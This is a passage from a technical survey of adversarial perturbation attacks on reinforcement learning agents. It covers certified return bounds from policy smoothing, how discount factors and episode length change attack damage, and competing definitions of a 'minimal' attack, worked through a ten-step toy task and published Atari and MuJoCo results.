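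1. For every adversary that makes random choices, there is one without randomness that does at least as much damage.
2. Over all possible tasks and victims, the worst case is the same as for an adversary that spends all of $B$ on the first number of the first observation. The noise is equally strong in every direction and at every step, so only the total distance matters.
3. Against that adversary, the problem is again a comparison of two normal distributions with centres $B$ apart, which gives the formula.

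In most real tasks, using the whole budget on the first observation would be a poor attack. In the toy task, the victim would lose 1 point. But Kumar and colleagues constructed a one-step game in which this attack lowers the probability exactly to the bound, so nobody can improve the formula without using more information about the task or the victim.

To bound the average return, they applied the formula to every possible threshold $c$ and combined the results. In Cartpole, for example, the victim gets a point for each step that it keeps a pole balanced. The average return is the sum of the probabilities of surviving to step 1, step 2 and so on, and the formula limits how far an attack can lower each one. They estimated the probabilities without an attack from 10,000 episodes, and the final bounds hold with 95% confidence.

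They tested the method in four environments, without discounting:

| Environment | Return | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Number of steps survived | Up to 200 steps |
| Mountain Car | 1 for reaching the goal in time, otherwise 0 | Up to 999 steps |
| Pong, one round | 1 for winning the point, otherwise 0 | About 100 steps |
| Freeway | Game score | 250 steps |

In Cartpole and one-round Pong, the average reward guaranteed for smoothed agents was higher than the average reward undefended agents earned under attack. The attack used its budget only when it could make the agent take an action with a much lower Q-value, and it stopped enlarging a perturbation as soon as the action changed.

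The smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. The certificates may have been loose for these tasks, or the attacks may have been weak. Noise makes an attack harder to target because the victim acts on one random draw that the adversary can't predict.

### Long episodes made of separate rounds

On a full 21-point game of Pong, the method's certificates fell below what undefended agents earned under attack, so they were of no practical use.

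The formula has to hold even for a task in which one perturbation ruins every later reward. In a full game of Pong, by contrast, each point is almost a fresh start. If an adversary needs a total $L_2$ norm of $B_1$ to win one point, winning 21 points takes about $\sqrt{21}\,B_1$, or 4.6 times as much. A longer game doesn't let the victim tolerate 4.6 times as much noise, so the certificate doesn't extend to these larger budgets. The gap between the certificate and the victim's actual robustness grows with the number of rounds.

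### Converting a per-step limit

*CROP* certifies returns under a per-step budget instead. Its authors, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), allow a perturbation with an $L_2$ norm of up to $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, where $H$ is now the length of the episode. The largest possible total is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{H} \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le \sqrt{H\varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{H}$$

so $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ takes the place of $B$. For a limit on summed sizes, the corresponding total would be $\varepsilon H$.

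One of the resulting bounds applies to percentiles of the return. Under attack, the $p$-th percentile is at least as high as the $p'$-th percentile without an attack, where

$$p' = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma}\right)$$

with both percentiles written as fractions. For the median, $p = 0.5$. If $\varepsilon = 0.1\sigma$, the guarantee weakens with the length of the episode:

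| Steps | $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ | The median under attack is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $0.5\sigma$ | the 31st percentile without an attack |
| 100 | $\sigma$ | the 16th percentile |
| 400 | $2\sigma$ | the 2nd percentile |

The conversion is safe but conservative, since every attack that meets the per-step limit also meets the total limit, but the total limit allows other attacks too. Over 100 steps, a total of $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ allows a single perturbation of size $10\varepsilon$, which the real adversary can't make. In the other direction, a certificate for a per-step limit of $\varepsilon$ covers an episode budget of only $B = \varepsilon$, since the adversary might use the whole budget at one step. Converting a limit to the other type and back therefore loses a factor of $\sqrt{H}$.

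Wu and colleagues also derive a bound on the average return, but it is much looser. It subtracts $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\varepsilon\sqrt{H}/\sigma$ times the range of possible returns. For a game with a return of 0 or 1, a win rate of 95% and $\varepsilon\sqrt{H} = \sigma$, it guarantees a win rate of only 15%, while Kumar and colleagues' formula gives 74%.

Their third method avoids the conversion by following the consequences of each changed action. It averages the victim's Q-values over random noise, and the victim acts on the averages. For each state, a formula based on the gaps between these averages gives the perturbation size below which another action can't replace the preferred one. The algorithm then explores every sequence of actions that an adversary with limit $\varepsilon$ might be able to cause, and takes the lowest return. In the toy task with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it would find the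 true minimum of 1.

This search works only if the environment is deterministic. The number of sequences also grows quickly, with nine steps of two possible actions each giving 512, although the algorithm saves work by discarding hopeless branches and reusing earlier results. With an episode budget, it would also have to record how much of the budget each sequence had used.

Wu and colleagues applied their methods to agents trained in nine ways in Pong, Freeway, CartPole and a driving simulator. On Freeway, the bound from the search often equalled the return under a PGD attack, in which case neither could be improved. In Pong, the search gave useful bounds only for small $\varepsilon$ and little noise. The perturbation needed to change an action also rose and fell in a regular cycle as play went back and forth, which a single limit for the whole episode doesn't show.

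### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Policy smoothing can certify any victim, but the certificate depends on how well the victim plays with noise. The usual approach is to add the same noise during training. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) instead trained DQN agents for the certificate itself in *CAMP in the Odyssey*. CAMP rewards a large gap between the two highest Q-values, since a larger gap makes the preferred action harder to change. Rewarding the gap directly made the network overestimate its Q-values, so they trained a second network in the ordinary way, and the first learned to imitate its choices while widening the gap.

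CAMP keeps the total $L_2$ budget and the certificate of Kumar and colleagues. It improved results most in a version of Cartpole with five frames of observation, where it doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1. The gains in Atari games were smaller, and the Pong test still covered only one round. Training for that test took 28 GPU hours, compared with 13 for the usual method.

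The certified returns were again well below the returns under actual attacks. In those attacks, the adversary could use its whole budget from the first step, and any unused budget carried over to the next. It didn't try to save the budget for the most damaging moments, so the measured returns probably overstate how well the agents would do against an adversary that planned better.

Other recent work certifies returns under different limits. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers an adversary that corrupts a stored training dataset. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, keep the attack on observations but allow other norms for the episode budget, including the sum of all absolute changes. They also replace the average return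 with a measure that penalises variation:

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{Var}[R], \qquad \beta < 0$$

where $R$ is the return and the approximation holds for $\beta$ close to 0. Two victims with the same average return can then have different certificates, and the more erratic one scores lower.

Their proof assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first observation, which, taken literally, would exclude an attack on the bridge in the toy task. For the summed budget, the result doesn't need this assumption. It relies on the fact that the attack can change the probability of any outcome by at most $2\Phi(B/2\sigma) - 1$, and the same limit follows from Kumar and colleagues' formula, which covers attacks at every step.

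The certificate for the summed budget can also be weaker than the older $L_2$ certificate, even though the summed budget is stricter. A sum of absolute changes is never smaller than their $L_2$ norm, so every attack within a summed budget of $B$ also falls within an $L_2$ budget of $B$, and the older certificate already applies to it. In a win-or-lose game with $p = 0.95$ and $B = \sigma$, the new certificate allows the win rate to fall by 38 percentage points, to 57%, while the older one guarantees 74%. A certificate that took full advantage of the stricter budget would guarantee more than the $L_2$ one.

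In the experiments, cautious training usually improved the certificate. In Lunar Lander, the certified return rose as the $\beta$ used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The reason may be the same as in a simpler task, where an agent decides when to repair a machine that wears out. A cautious agent repairs the machine earlier, so a false reading of the machine's condition is less likely to change the decision. An agent that is too cautious lowers its return by making repairs the machine doesn't need.

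## How the reward horizon changes the size of an attack

The damage that a perturbation does depends on how far ahead rewards count. Three quantities affect this, and papers often call each of them "the horizon":

- The episode length $T$ is the number of steps before the task ends or time runs out.
- The discount factor $\gamma$ gives a reward $k$ steps away a weight of $\gamma^k$. In an endless task the weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.
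- The planning window $H$ is the number of future steps that an adversary considers when it chooses a perturbation.

An attack can also involve more than one discount factor. The victim's $\gamma$ shaped its policy during training and is built into its Q-values, so an adversary that relies on those Q-values implicitly uses the same $\gamma$. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning has its own discount factor, and whoever measures the damage may use a third, often $\gamma = 1$.

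### The most damaging step depends on the discount factor

In the toy task, a wrong action on the bridge at step 4 removes 70% of the undiscounted return. The table shows how this share changes with the discount factor and the episode length. In the 100-step version, the bridge is still at step 4 and the other 99 steps are ordinary.

| $\gamma$ | 10 steps: bridge only | 10 steps: step 1 only | 100 steps: bridge only | 100 steps: step 1 only |
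|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 97% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 69% | 10% | 95% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 58% | 15% | 73% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |

At $\gamma = 0.5$, the first reward is worth about as much as all later rewards combined, so a harmless slip at step 1 reduces the discounted return four times as much as the fall. Making the episode ten times longer barely changes this, because the extra rewards have almost no weight. The fall reduces the return more than the slip only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.69.

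Discounting also changes the best use of a budget. Suppose the perturbation sizes can total at most 0.3, enough to attack either the bridge or three ordinary steps. Without discounting, the bridge is the better target. At $\gamma = 0.8$, attacking steps 1 to 3 reduces the victim's discounted return by 2.44, while the fall reduces it by only 2.02.

Episode length can also change which attack is smallest. To bring the undiscounted return down to 3 in the ten-step task, the adversary can change seven ordinary actions, with a total $L_2$ norm of $0.1\sqrt{7} \approx 0.26$, or make one slightly larger change of 0.3 on the bridge. With 100 steps, reaching the same return takes 97 small changes, with a total norm of about 0.98, while the bridge attack still takes 0.3. The two attacks are the same size at 12 steps, and the bridge attack is smaller in any longer episode.

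### Adding up the cost of wrong actions

The performance difference lemma gives the loss from any set of changed actions. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) credits Kakade and Langford (2002) with one of its first statements. Under attack, the victim behaves as if it had a different policy, $\pi'(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s+\delta)$. If $J$ is the expected discounted return and $t$ counts from 0, then

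$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t A^\pi(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The states and actions are those that occur under attack, but each advantage assumes that the victim plays normally afterwards. The short proof in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) works as follows:

1. The expected advantage at step $t$ equals the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$.
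2. Multiply this by $\gamma^t$ and add up the steps. Each value term cancels against one from the next step, which leaves only the first.
3. The remainder is the return under attack minus $V^\pi(s_0)$, the victim's normal return.

Steps without an attack contribute nothing, because the average advantage of the victim's own choices is zero.

If no wrong action costs more than $\Delta$ in advantage, the total loss is at most

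$$\Delta\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

which is $100\Delta$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. An adversary who attacks only $n$ steps can cause a loss of at most $\Delta(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$. For ten attacks at $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about $9.6\Delta$.

The lemma gives the exact loss. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the fall from the bridge has an advantage of −5.22, and three steps of discounting multiply this by 0.729. The resulting loss is 3.80, or 58% of the normal return of 6.51. The simpler bound $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ is 52, eight times the most the victim could lose, because it allows for a fall at every step.

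$\Delta$ also depends on the horizon. *Narrowing the Gap between Adversarial and Stochastic MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the fact that if rewards lie between 0 and $M$, the advantage at step $h$ of a $T$-step episode is at most $M(T-h+1)$ in absolute value, the maximum reward obtainable from that step onward. A longer horizon can therefore increase both the reward lost to one mistake and the number of mistakes.

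### The value-loss bound

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used a related result to bound the damage of any attack with a per-step budget:

$$\max_s \left\{V^\pi(s) - V^{\pi,\nu^*}(s)\right\} \le \alpha\, \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward for one step. $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two sets give positive probability to none of the same actions. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is 19,802 times $R_{\max}$.

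The constant is slightly wrong. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, traced the error to a missing factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in one term of the proof. The corrected constant is

$$\alpha = \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ dependence also follows from the lemma. Two Q-values can differ by at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so shifting the action probabilities by $D_{TV}$ in one step lowers the expected Q-value by at most $2R_{\max}D_{TV}/(1-\gamma)$. Substituting this bound for $\Delta$ adds the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

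At $\gamma = 0.99$, the correction raises the constant by only 1%, to 20,000. At $\gamma = 0.5$, it raises the constant from 6 to 8, and an example shows that 6 is too low. Suppose the victim is walking along an endless bridge. It earns 1 for each step it stays on, and −1 for a fall and for every step after it. It never falls without an attack, and the attack gives it a 10% chance of falling at each step. The loss is then 0.73, which is above the original bound of 0.6 but within the corrected bound of 0.8.

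The bound is too loose to be useful for most victims. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted return always lies between $-100R_{\max}$ and $100R_{\max}$, so no attack can reduce it by more than $200R_{\max}$. The bound is below $200R_{\max}$ only if $D_{TV}$ is under 1% in every state. If a perturbation can raise the probability of a wrong action from 1% to 3% in even one state, the bound gives no information.

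For a DQN agent, $D_{TV}$ is 0 if the agent's top-rated action stays the same and 1 if it changes. The bound is then either 0, which shows that the attack has no effect, or far larger than any possible loss. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example with $\gamma = 0.99$ in which the best ordinary policy has a value of 100 in every state. An adversary who can misreport the state makes every action wrong and reduces the value to 0. The true loss is therefore 100, but the bound is about 20,000. A policy that ignores its observations and acts at random has a value of 50 with or without the attack. Its $D_{TV}$ is 0, so the bound is exact.

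A better proof could not lower the constant in the corrected bound much without using more information about the task. On the path made entirely of bridges, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 0.1% chance of falling at each step, the value drops by 18.2, and the bound is 20. Most tasks have far fewer places where a mistake is irreversible than this path does.

Andam and colleagues replace the largest $D_{TV}$ with an average over the states that the victim normally visits. This tightens the bound when only a few states are vulnerable, but the bound is often still too loose. If the adversary in the toy task can change the action only on the bridge, the averaged bound at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 14.6, while the true loss is 3.8 and the victim's whole return is 6.5.

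Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, use the uncorrected constant in a guarantee for pruned networks, which have some weights set to zero. They bound $D_{TV}$ by $\varepsilon$ times a limit on how strongly the network reacts to its input. Pruning can't raise that limit, so it can't worsen the guarantee, and the error in the constant doesn't affect this argument. The theorem doesn't prove the title's claim, though, because lowering an upper bound on the loss doesn't necessarily lower the loss. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose. For an agent that chooses from a list of actions, with $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.075$ and a reaction limit of 1, the bound is about $371R_{\max}$, well above the largest possible loss of $200R_{\max}$.

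The bound has been more useful as a guide to training. Zhang and colleagues train agents with a penalty on changes in behaviour within $B(s)$, but leave out the huge constant. A similar problem arose in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), which their proof builds on. The penalties derived from the theory were so steep for $\gamma$ close to 1 that they would have allowed only small training steps, so Achiam and colleagues instead set a fixed limit on how much the policy could change.

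### When a mistake ends the episode

CartPole pays one point per step and ends the episode when the pole tips too far. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, earns reward for staying upright and moving forward, and its episode ends if it falls. In both, a single fall loses all the reward that would have come later. The time limit affects how large this loss looks. If an attack topples the pole after 50 steps, the victim loses 75% of its return in a 200-step version of CartPole and 90% in a 500-step version.

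In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, whatever the robot does. A stumble slows the robot somewhat, but it can still earn more reward if it recovers.

Early termination also limits how much an adversary can take away. The learned adversary that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021 left Hopper with an average return of 636 but pushed HalfCheetah's below zero. Hopper's return had a standard deviation of 9 over 50 episodes, which suggests that Hopper fell at about the same point each time. It would take about 200 steps to earn 636 at its usual rate of reward. HalfCheetah kept losing points by running the wrong way until the episode reached its time limit.

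When an episode ends, the victim no longer receives the rewards that would have followed. Ending it early helps the adversary if those rewards would have had a positive total under further attack, and helps the victim if the total would have been negative, as with the lander that crashed before it could lose more reward.

Recent defences show a similar contrast, although the evidence is mixed. Andam and colleagues tested each agent against 2,328 trained attackers. In each task, the agent with the best return under its strongest type of attack had these results:

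| Task | $\varepsilon$ | Ends on a fall | No attack | Strongest attack | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | No | 4,983 | 4,802 | 4% |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | Yes | 5,585 | 4,644 | 17% |
| Hopper | 0.075 | Yes | 2,617 | 1,487 | 43% |

The two robots whose episodes end when they fall lost more, despite tighter limits on the perturbation. But the robots also differ in how hard it is to stay balanced, so these figures don't isolate the effect of ending an episode on a fall.

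### Attacking one sum and reporting another

Many papers define the adversary's goal with a discount factor and then report undiscounted returns. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 theorem requires $\gamma < 1$, but they report average total rewards per episode. In their 2021 grid world, both the agent and the adversary use $\gamma = 0.9$, yet they give the agent's return under attack as $-\infty$ because the agent repeatedly walks into a trap worth −1. Even hitting a trap at every step would give a discounted return of only −10.

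The mismatch can make a victim look safer than it is. Suppose an adversary in the toy task can attack only one step and minimises the discounted return at $\gamma = 0.5$. It attacks step 1, and the reported undiscounted return is 9. An adversary with the same budget that minimises the undiscounted return attacks the bridge, and the return is 3.

A limit on the discounted loss may also allow a large undiscounted one. Andam and colleagues trained their best Hopper agent with a method that aims to keep the discounted loss under attack below 20%. In one set of attacks, the agent's average undiscounted episode return fell by 42%. The method only approximates its constraint, so the agent may have missed the target, but it could also have met the target and still lost this much undiscounted return. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that earns the same reward at each step and falls after 300 of 1,000 steps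 loses about 5% of its discounted return and 70% of its undiscounted return.

An undiscounted total reward is usually easier to interpret because a robot's owner, for example, cares about the whole journey. If the adversary optimised a discounted sum, reporting that sum as well shows how well the attack achieved its objective.

### Delayed rewards and recovery

If all the reward comes at the end, the discount factor doesn't change the share of the return that a fatal mistake removes. Suppose the toy task gives no reward until step 10, and then gives 10 points if the victim has crossed the bridge. A fall removes 100% of the return at any $\gamma$ above 0, and wrong actions at other steps don't reduce it. An adversary that looks only at the immediate reward can't tell the bridge from any other step.

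Discounting matters when an attack delays the reward without preventing it. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for reaching a goal, and an attack sends it on a ten-step detour. The detour leaves its undiscounted return unchanged but cuts its discounted return by 65% at $\gamma = 0.9$. If the detour makes the robot miss a time limit, both returns fall to zero.

The effect of episode length depends on whether the victim can recover. If it recovers within $k$ steps of an attack and loses at most $m$ points at each step, the attack lowers the return by at most $km$, however long the episode is. Removing half the return from a longer episode then takes more attacks. If the victim can't recover, one early attack may be enough at any length.

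Recovery depends on the victim's policy as well as the task. Lee and colleagues attacked a simulated two-legged walker that had learned to keep one knee bent and drag itself along with the other leg. They suspect that this gait was so stable that few perturbations could do much damage.

### Planning windows that are too short or too long

An adversary may need to look well past the dangerous moment to see why it matters. Suppose an adversary in the ten-step toy task has a summed budget of 0.3, plans from step 1, and counts only the undiscounted rewards inside its window:

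| Window | Loss from three ordinary mistakes | Loss from the fall, as far as the window reaches | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 3 | Not visible | Ordinary steps |
| 4 steps | 3 | 1 | Ordinary steps |
| 6 steps | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 7 steps | 3 | 4 | Bridge |

The bridge comes at step 4, but the adversary needs a seven-step window to choose it. With a shorter window, it may use up its budget before it reaches the bridge. A four-step window would be enough if the adversary added an accurate estimate of the value beyond the window. If that estimate comes from the victim's Q-function, however, it includes the victim's discount factor.

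A longer window requires predicting further ahead, so errors build up. If each predicted step has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all 20 steps of a 20-step prediction are right only 36% of the time. This is why the critical point attack does not use predicted rewards.

Replanning after every step, as in the look-ahead attack, limits these errors but can't recover any budget the adversary has already used. Lee and colleagues found that shorter windows usually made that attack stronger, but in some tests a longer window did more damage. They attribute the exceptions to differences in how agents fail. Finding the best window therefore requires testing several, and an attack's failure with one window is weak evidence that the victim is robust.

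## What "minimal" can mean

A minimal attack is the cheapest attack that does enough damage, so defining one takes a success threshold and a measure of cost. Let $\Delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_L)$ be the perturbations in an episode, $C(\Delta)$ their cost, $J(\Delta)$ the victim's expected return under them, and $c$ the threshold. The adversary solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\ C(\Delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\Delta) \le c$$

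The minimum-norm attack on a classifier is the same problem with a single step. Suppose the classifier earns 1 for the correct label and 0 for any other, and $C$ is the norm of the perturbation. Every threshold from 0 up to but not including 1 requires a wrong label, so the choice among these thresholds doesn't matter.

An agent's return can take many values, so each threshold gives a different problem. With no threshold, the cheapest attack is to do nothing.

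Qu and colleagues, who changed a few pixels in a few frames, called their attacks minimalistic but set no threshold on return. Their search succeeds on a frame if it makes another action more probable than the victim's usual one. They argue from Bellman's principle of optimality that such a change lowers the return, but that holds only if the victim plays optimally and no other action is equally good. Their results show that very small attacks can ruin an agent's play, but not which attack is the smallest that reduces the score to a given level.

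*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) fully specifies its attack problem. The adversary alters the rewards before training so that the victim learns a policy the adversary chose. The attack succeeds if that policy's average reward exceeds every other policy's by a set margin, and its size is the norm of the change in rewards. A policy's average reward depends linearly on the rewards, so for the usual norms the problem is convex and a standard solver can find the true minimum. Attacks on a neural network's observations don't have this convex structure.

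### Four costs for the same damage

With $c = 3$ in the toy task, the adversary can change either seven ordinary actions or only the action on the bridge. Both attacks leave a return of exactly 3.

| Cost | Seven ordinary changes | One change on the bridge | Cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest size | 0.1 | 0.3 | Seven changes |
| Number of attacked steps | 7 | 1 | Bridge |
| Summed size | 0.7 | 0.3 | Bridge |
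| Total $L_2$ norm | 0.265 | 0.3 | Seven changes |

The lowest possible cost also depends on the threshold:

| Return at most | Largest size | Attacked steps | Summed size | Total $L_2$ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.141 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.265 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.346 |

The minimal attacks under the four costs differ most in the middle of the table. For a return of 0, attacking steps 1 to 4 is minimal under all four costs, because no other attack achieves that return.

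A minimal attack can also do less damage than its size allows. If we measure an attack's size by its largest single change, seven changes of 0.1 are minimal for a return of 3, but nine changes of 0.1 would do more damage at the same size.

### The frontier between cost and damage

An attack lies on the Pareto frontier if no other attack does at least as much damage with a smaller budget, or more damage with the same budget. If the budget is measured by summed size, the toy task's frontier starts with a loss of 1 point at 0.1 and 2 points at 0.2, then jumps to 7 points at 0.3 and ends with 10 points at 0.6. A minimum-norm attack fixes the damage and finds the smallest budget that achieves it, while a fixed-budget attack fixes the budget and finds the most damage it allows.

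The jump at 0.3 is typical of hard limits on a total. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that must never exceed a limit on total cost, the same constraint an adversary with an episode budget faces. They showed that a tiny change in the budget or the costs can abruptly change the best achievable value. In the toy task, raising the summed budget from 0.29 to 0.3 lowers the worst return from 8 to 3. A small error in measuring perturbations can therefore cause a large error in the predicted damage.

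*Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) plots such a curve for a small task. The adversary makes the agent mistake one set of transition probabilities for another, and the average cost of these deceptions must stay within a budget. The damage grows with the budget up to 0.711 and does not increase beyond that. At that point, the loss is about 44% of the highest state value without an attack.

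*The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) describes a budget that limits both the number of pixels changed in a frame and how often the adversary may attack, for example one frame in every $B_f$. If $B_f = 2$ in the toy task, the adversary can attack at most five of the ten steps. This rules out the seven small changes but not the attack on the bridge.

### Resilience and robustness

*RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) proposed two measures, each a point on the frontier. Resilience is the fewest perturbations that cause the greatest possible return loss. Robustness is the greatest return loss an adversary can cause with a fixed number of perturbations. In the toy task, the victim's resilience is 4 perturbations, and its robustness for one perturbation is a return loss of 7.

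One study aims to measure how well a policy copes with wrong actions, separately from how easily changes to the input alter its network's output. It therefore assumes that every perturbation makes the victim take the action with the lowest Q-value. The adversary, a DQN agent, observes the state and the victim's intended action and decides at each step whether to attack.

The victims played CartPole with a maximum score of 500. A2C is a close relative of A3C, and PPO2 is a version of PPO.

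| Victim | Average perturbations, no limit | Average return loss, no limit | Return loss, limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.95 | 491 | 462.5 |
| PPO2 | 7.72 | 490 | 268.2 |
| A2C | 8.71 | 488 | 224 |

The three victims appear similarly resilient, since each loses nearly all its reward with seven to nine perturbations. At a limit of five, however, the DQN agent loses about twice as much reward as the A2C agent. Comparing policies at a single point on the frontier can therefore miss a large difference between them.

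The figures for the limit of five may understate what five well-chosen perturbations can do, because they come from the training runs and the adversary may not have been fully trained. The adversary's reward allows more than five perturbations, but subtracts 5 points instead of 1 for each extra one. Against the A2C agent, four extra perturbations would subtract 20 points and could add more than 260 points of damage, so a fully trained adversary should have exceeded the limit.

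Most of the attacks came in the first few steps of the episode. Behzadan and Hsu see this as evidence against Lin and colleagues, who they say believe attacks work best near the end. But Lin and colleagues time attacks by how strongly the victim prefers an action, at any point in the episode. More importantly, a loss of 491 out of 500 means the pole fell after about nine steps, so there were almost no later steps to attack.

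### A price for each perturbation

Behzadan and Hsu's adversary has no fixed threshold. It pays a price for each perturbation and weighs that against the damage:

$$\max_{\Delta}\ J(0) - J(\Delta) - \lambda\, C(\Delta)$$

Here $J(0)$ is the return without an attack and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. The adversary keeps attacking as long as another unit of cost removes more than $\lambda$ points of return, so $\lambda$ determines where on the frontier it stops. In the toy task, with cost measured by the number of attacks, the adversary doesn't attack at all if $\lambda$ is above 7. It attacks only the bridge if $\lambda$ is between 1 and 7, and steps 1 to 4 if $\lambda$ is below 1.

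With a penalty of exactly 1 per attack, which Behzadan and Hsu used, the adversary's net gain is 6 whether it attacks one, two, three or four times. The number of attacks it learns to make would then depend on random variation in training. The penalty also has to suit the scale of the rewards. If every reward were ten times larger, a penalty of 1 would have the same effect as a penalty of 0.1 at the original scale.

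Some minimal attacks can't be found by penalizing size, whatever the penalty per unit. The smallest attack by summed size that brings the return to 8 causes two ordinary mistakes and has a total size of 0.2. It removes 1 point of return per 0.1 of size, while the attack on the bridge removes 2.3 points per 0.1. Any penalty low enough to make the two mistakes worthwhile therefore makes the attack on the bridge more worthwhile.

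A discount factor can act as a second, hidden penalty on time. As Fan and colleagues point out, it encourages an adversary to reach its goal in fewer time steps, which is different from using fewer attacks. Behzadan and Hsu's adversary uses $\gamma = 0.99$ and receives about 490 points when the pole falls. If the pole falls at step 10 instead of step 9, the discounted value of that reward drops by about 5 points, which equals the penalty for five perturbations. The adversary therefore gains more from finishing a step sooner than from using one fewer perturbation, so its perturbation count may be higher than the true minimum.

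### Bounds from above and below

An attack that reaches the threshold shows that the minimum cost is no higher than that attack's cost. A certificate that guarantees a return above the threshold for budget $B$ shows that the minimum cost is higher than $B$. For example, with policy smoothing, if a victim wins 95% of its games under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, pushing its win rate below 50% takes a perturbation with a total $L_2$ norm of more than $1.645\sigma$. One theorem by Wang and colleagues gives, for a chosen expected return, a perturbation size within which the return can't fall below that value.

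Behzadan and Hsu call their perturbation counts a "loose lower bound" on resilience. For the adversary they tested, the counts are an upper bound on the minimum number of perturbations needed, because better training might have found an attack that used fewer. A real adversary's perturbations sometimes fail, so it might need more, and the counts are neither an upper nor a lower bound on its minimum.

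The gap between the two kinds of bound is often wide. In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) trained smoothed agents for Atari games and tested them with both attacks and certificates. One Freeway agent normally scored 34. A certificate guaranteed a score of at least 28 under an $L_2$ limit of 0.005 per step, while an attack with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.04 reduced the average score to 20.4. Changing every pixel by 0.04 in an 84 × 84 image, the usual size for these games, gives an $L_2$ norm of about 3.4. The smallest per-step $L_2$ limit that lets an adversary push the score below 28 is therefore between 0.005 and 3.4, and the upper figure is nearly 700 times the lower. This comparison is rough because the certificate covers a percentile of the score and the attack result is an average.

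Better attacks lower the upper bound. At an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05, the same Freeway agent scored 32 points under ordinary PGD. Sun and colleagues modified PGD so that, before computing each gradient, it adds the same kind of noise that the victim adds, and the score fell to 6.6.

Certificates are often too low because they allow for more than an adversary can do. Li and colleagues replace the set of episodes that an attack could produce with a larger set that is easier to search. The worst case in the larger set is at least as bad, so the certificate is still valid, but the set also includes episodes that no attack could produce. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes a similar approach and gets tighter bounds on the average return than earlier methods.

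The same work also covers attacks that change the victim's actions directly. The victim protects itself by deliberately taking its worst action with probability $p$. If it does this 10% of the time, forcing that action at one step makes any outcome at most ten times as likely. But in the toy task, this protection would make the victim fall off the bridge in a tenth of episodes even without an attack.

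A certificate can also be too large if one of its inputs is wrong. One method in CROP needs the range of the victim's Q-values, which CROP estimates from sample episodes. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the certified perturbation size is 0.007 if the range runs from −10 to 10, and 0.086 if it runs from −3.5 to 3.5. Underestimating the range could make the certificate about 12 times too large.

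The bounds can be easier to obtain when the adversary poisons the training environment. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020) gets its upper bound by constructing one particular attack, which changes either rewards or transitions, whichever lowers the value of an unwanted action more per unit of cost. The lower bound is a cost that every successful attack must meet or exceed.

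### How hard the minimum is to compute

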